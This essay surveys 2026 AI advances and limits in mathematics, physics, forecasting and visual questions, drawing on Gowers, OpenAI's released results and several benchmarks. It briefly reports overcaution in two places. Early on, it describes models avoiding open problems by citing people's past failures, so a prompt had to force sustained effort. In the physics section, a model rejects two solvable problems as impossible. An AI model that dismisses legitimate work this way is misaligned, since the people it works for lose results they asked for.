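In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, one can choose loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them, unless some line is the only link between two parts of the graph. A loop that crossed such a line could not return without crossing it again. In a cube, the borders of the six faces are a suitable set of loops, since each of the 12 edges belongs to two faces.

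Mathematicians had proved many special cases of the conjecture. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the new proof needed few new ideas and got a little more out of methods people had already tried. Noga Alon of Princeton University found the proof surprisingly short. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that experts spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

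The prompt, which OpenAI published, told the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Sutherland said most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort. Many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid working on an open problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it.

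On the middle position, RL teaches a model when to do things. Here people had to decide when the model should stop. The model's own tendency looks like a narrow heuristic of giving up on any problem labelled "unsolved". Once the prompt overrode that heuristic, the model could use the time.

### What Gowers thought the models were good at

The next month, OpenAI announced solutions to ten important open problems from mathematics and the theory of computing. A few days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) discussed what the solved problems had in common. He began by noting that nearly all the most famous successes were examples or counterexamples. The models had found objects that people had looked for or thought impossible, but had proved fewer deep theorems about all objects of a given kind.

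He doubts that models have a special talent for statements of the form "there is an object such that", because logical form is a poor guide to what a problem is like. One famous theorem states that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. Nobody would describe proving it as finding an example, because all the difficulty is in dealing with every large odd number. Almost any proof also requires finding something, such as an intermediate property that follows from what is known and implies what is wanted.

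Gowers's own explanation is that the models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. They should therefore do best where the right approach is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He sees some support for this in experts' reactions to the proofs. Many are amazed at first, then decide that the approach was not so novel and that a suitable expert with the right small hint could have found it.

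Gowers lists eight ways of looking for an example. Some suit a fast searcher with wide knowledge, such as checking the standard examples one by one, or picking an object at random and proving that it probably works. Others require a sense of whether an approach is making progress. In successive approximation, for instance, a mathematician makes a guess, works out why it fails and uses that to make a better one. Gowers calls this sense "nose", and he had the impression that the models did not quite have it yet. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often report that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

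Speed can make up for weaker judgment about which steps to try, but only up to a point. Suppose a proof takes 12 choices in a row. A mathematician who can narrow each choice to two options has 4,096 lines to explore. A model that can only narrow each choice to three has 531,441, about 130 times as many, but it still finishes first if it works 1,000 times as fast. If the proof takes 24 choices, the model has about 17,000 times as many lines to explore and falls behind even at that speed. Gowers expects people to keep an advantage longest, if they keep one at all, on deep problems like this with many branches.

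Gowers gives two reasons why training might not supply the missing sense. Published proofs omit the false starts of the people who found them, and a model that can search so widely has little incentive to prune. The first reason applies better to pre-training than to RL, which trains a model on its own attempts, including the failed ones. The second also applies to RL, because a reward for the final result does not depend on how many dead ends came before it. He suggests penalising dead ends.

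### 372 results in a day

His description of the pattern soon went out of date. In September, OpenAI used an internal model to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* has the background). That result was still an example, a flow for which the equations break down. On 6 October the company released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's strongest paid service.

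In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. OpenAI classed 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

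The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. If the failures took as long as the successes, each result took about 32 hours of thinking, counting failed attempts. That is still not much, and it fits Gowers's picture of a fast worker who can tolerate failure. The 372 solved problems are the ones that suited the model, and a list of the other 3,600 would be at least as informative about the limits of its methods.

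Two of the results bear on whether the proofs contain anything new. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from thin regions along the strip's edges. In 199 pages, the model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which clears a quarter of the strip. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of this that did not also settle the full hypothesis. Yet the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new sieve result. OpenAI says that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, so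 it probably took far more than three hours.

The other result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole-number solutions since 1970. The obvious way to extend it was to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a formula of a certain kind, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a formula, so its overall strategy differs from the obvious one, whatever methods its individual steps use.

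### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis.

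Alpöge released the proof in Lean and has not yet written it up in ordinary form. It runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026). Before any outside expert had reviewed the proof, Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, called it the biggest thing that has ever happened in mathematics (*Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, The Straits Times, 2026). Judging from Alpöge's remarks, Conrey thought it "seriously complicated" and doubted that any human was about to find it, though he expects that simpler proofs exist.

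It is hard to say which side of the dispute this result supports. Gowers had speculated that the models succeed by methods a human would consider extremely inefficient, and such a method could produce a 250,000-page proof on a very deep problem. The proof could equally contain a powerful new idea among a lot of routine checking. Gowers's test for real originality is whether a method is new and surprising but seems natural in hindsight. His example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line. Mathematicians spent the following months finding out what else its technique could do. Nobody can yet apply this test to Alpöge's proof, since he says that even he has not mastered all the mathematics in it.

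Alpöge also worked back and forth with Claude, and the proof does not show which of them made the important choices. Nestor Guillen, a visiting professor at New York University, took the exchange as a sign of AI working "more like a tool".

### Why joining known methods fits both views

According to several of these judgments, the models mostly combine known methods. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts the advances into counterexamples and new applications of existing techniques that human experts did not know or did not think to use. François Charton of the company AxiomMath told Physics World that language models have proved useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature.

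Defenders of the many-heuristics view could take this as confirmation. They would say the model has a large library of arguments, each triggered by problems similar to those the argument has solved before, and that the model tries combinations of them until one works.

But combining known methods requires choosing which ones to combine. Suppose that a model knows 1,000 techniques and that each open problem can be solved by exactly one pair of them, out of 499,500 possible pairs. If the model needs a minute to sketch how a pair might work, it can try 180 pairs in three hours. Choosing at random, it would solve one or two problems out of 4,000. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved 372. I invented the number of techniques and the sketching time, and a real problem may be solvable by several combinations or need more than two techniques, but the model was almost certainly not choosing at random.

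A model could choose the right methods in two ways. It might have many thousands of narrow associations, such as one between a particular kind of graph problem and a particular lemma. Or it might work out what an argument lacks and look for something that supplies it, which would be a general procedure applied to familiar material. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time combining known methods, and few people conclude that they have no general methods. The model must also make the chosen methods fit together, and when two techniques have never been combined before, it cannot look up how. It could reason about why they clash or make many small adjustments and check each one, and the finished proof would look the same.

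The small-model experiments give this some support, since those models often failed to combine two skills that they had separately. A model that combines research techniques in hundreds of problems has clearly overcome that difficulty, but this doesn't show whether it did so through a general ability to combine skills or through very extensive practice at combining mathematical ones.

Gowers raises the same problem about originality. When a model seems to have a deep idea, nobody can be sure that it did not adapt a human mathematician's deep idea from an argument in the literature. He proposes testing weaker models, partly shielded from the literature, on a carefully designed set of problems to see what the problems they solve have in common.

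### Calculations in physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They ran five models with ordinary agent software, once with web search and once without. All the models could write and run programs.

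| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions.

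One problem asks for a quantity for a kind of black hole in four dimensions. A published paper covers the five-dimensional case, so the solver has to adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. An author of that paper needed about a day to solve the problem. Even with web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This is how a heuristic fails when a problem resembles a known one but differs in an important way. The two strongest models adapted the formulas correctly.

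The models did almost as well without web search, although many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. That knowledge came from training, most likely pre-training, but the models still had to recognise which formula applied, adapt it and calculate without slips. The researchers deliberately chose such "turn-the-crank" problems, so the strong scores are good evidence that the models can adapt known formulas reliably, but weak evidence that they can invent new methods.

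The one problem that no model solved works in the opposite direction, giving the solver a curve and asking for a differential equation that produces it. Solving it requires interpreting the question somewhat freely. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are not good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier but equally interesting one, and when asked for new problems they concentrate on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers did not measure this, but it is close to what Gowers means by a missing nose.

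### Forecasting

Forecasting is less like mathematics, because forecasters have to weigh conflicting and incomplete news. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and programs, in September 2026. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

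The general-procedure view predicts gains like this. The controlled experiments had found that mathematics training brought little or no gain on tests that depend on knowledge, so either much larger training runs transfer better or the gain has another source. Better knowledge from pre-training would improve forecasts, and so would better software for finding news. A company could also train a model directly on old forecasting questions, since their answers are known.

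### Failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related questions, the average fell to 85.8%.

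Independent slips would account for much of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time makes at least one mistake in four tries about 11% of the time. More relevant here, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved results on visual questions far less than on text and symbols. The exact share depends on the choice of questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

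A likely reason is that a trace cannot restore information that the model never extracted from the picture. If the model's internal representation doesn't record whether the third mug is steaming, more reasoning won't help it find out. Brown's point that deliberation depends on the quality of the underlying judgment would then apply to seeing as well. In that case the failures are weak evidence about whether the model's reasoning methods are general, just as a short-sighted person's mistakes are weak evidence about their logic.

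Evidence from other visual tests is mixed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models and attributes 53% to visual perception, 41% to inferring things that the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) instead uses diagrams, such as grids of black and white cells and networks of arrows, and also had the models transcribe what they saw. In 68% of the wrong answers, the transcription was exact, so the model had seen the diagram correctly and then computed the wrong thing. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort, the share was 80%, and the remaining errors also occurred when the model received the same diagram as text. At least on diagrams, then, some errors that look like failures of perception are failures to carry out a procedure.

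### Judging research proposals

Models also struggle with tasks that have no answer key. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

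Newer models did no better than older ones at comparing two written proposals, which counts somewhat against the general-procedure view. If RL had taught a general method of weighing considerations, one would expect it to help at least a little with this task. The test is small, though, and expert opinion is an uncertain standard. The result also fits the simpler explanation that models improve most where training can check their answers, since nobody can quickly check which of two research projects would have turned out better.

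### What companies do not disclose

The controlled experiments could identify transfer because the researchers knew what each model had practised. Nobody outside the companies knows this for the models in this section, so their scores alone are not enough to identify transfer. If GPT-6 Astra had RL on thousands of physics calculations, its 49 correct answers would show that practice works. If its RL had covered only mathematics and programming, the same answers would be strong evidence that skill carries over, at least to a neighbouring subject.

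The failures are just as ambiguous. A model may be poor at counting mugs because training on visual questions does not help much, or because its developers included few such questions in its training. Unless we know which, we cannot treat the errors as evidence of a limit on generality.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted and roughly how much compute it used for its October results. For ten of the results, it also published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", although they are compressed accounts written afterwards. These disclosures don't show what kinds of problem the model trained on, or how well its base model would have done.

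The models cannot have recalled complete solutions to the open problems, because nobody had solved them before. This is slightly less certain for the physics problems. Some of the specialists used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks. But a new problem can still be of a familiar kind. A model's training data cannot include a question about next month's election, but it may include thousands about past elections. To test transfer in the leading models, outsiders would need a list of the domains that the models' RL covered, so that they could look for one it left out.
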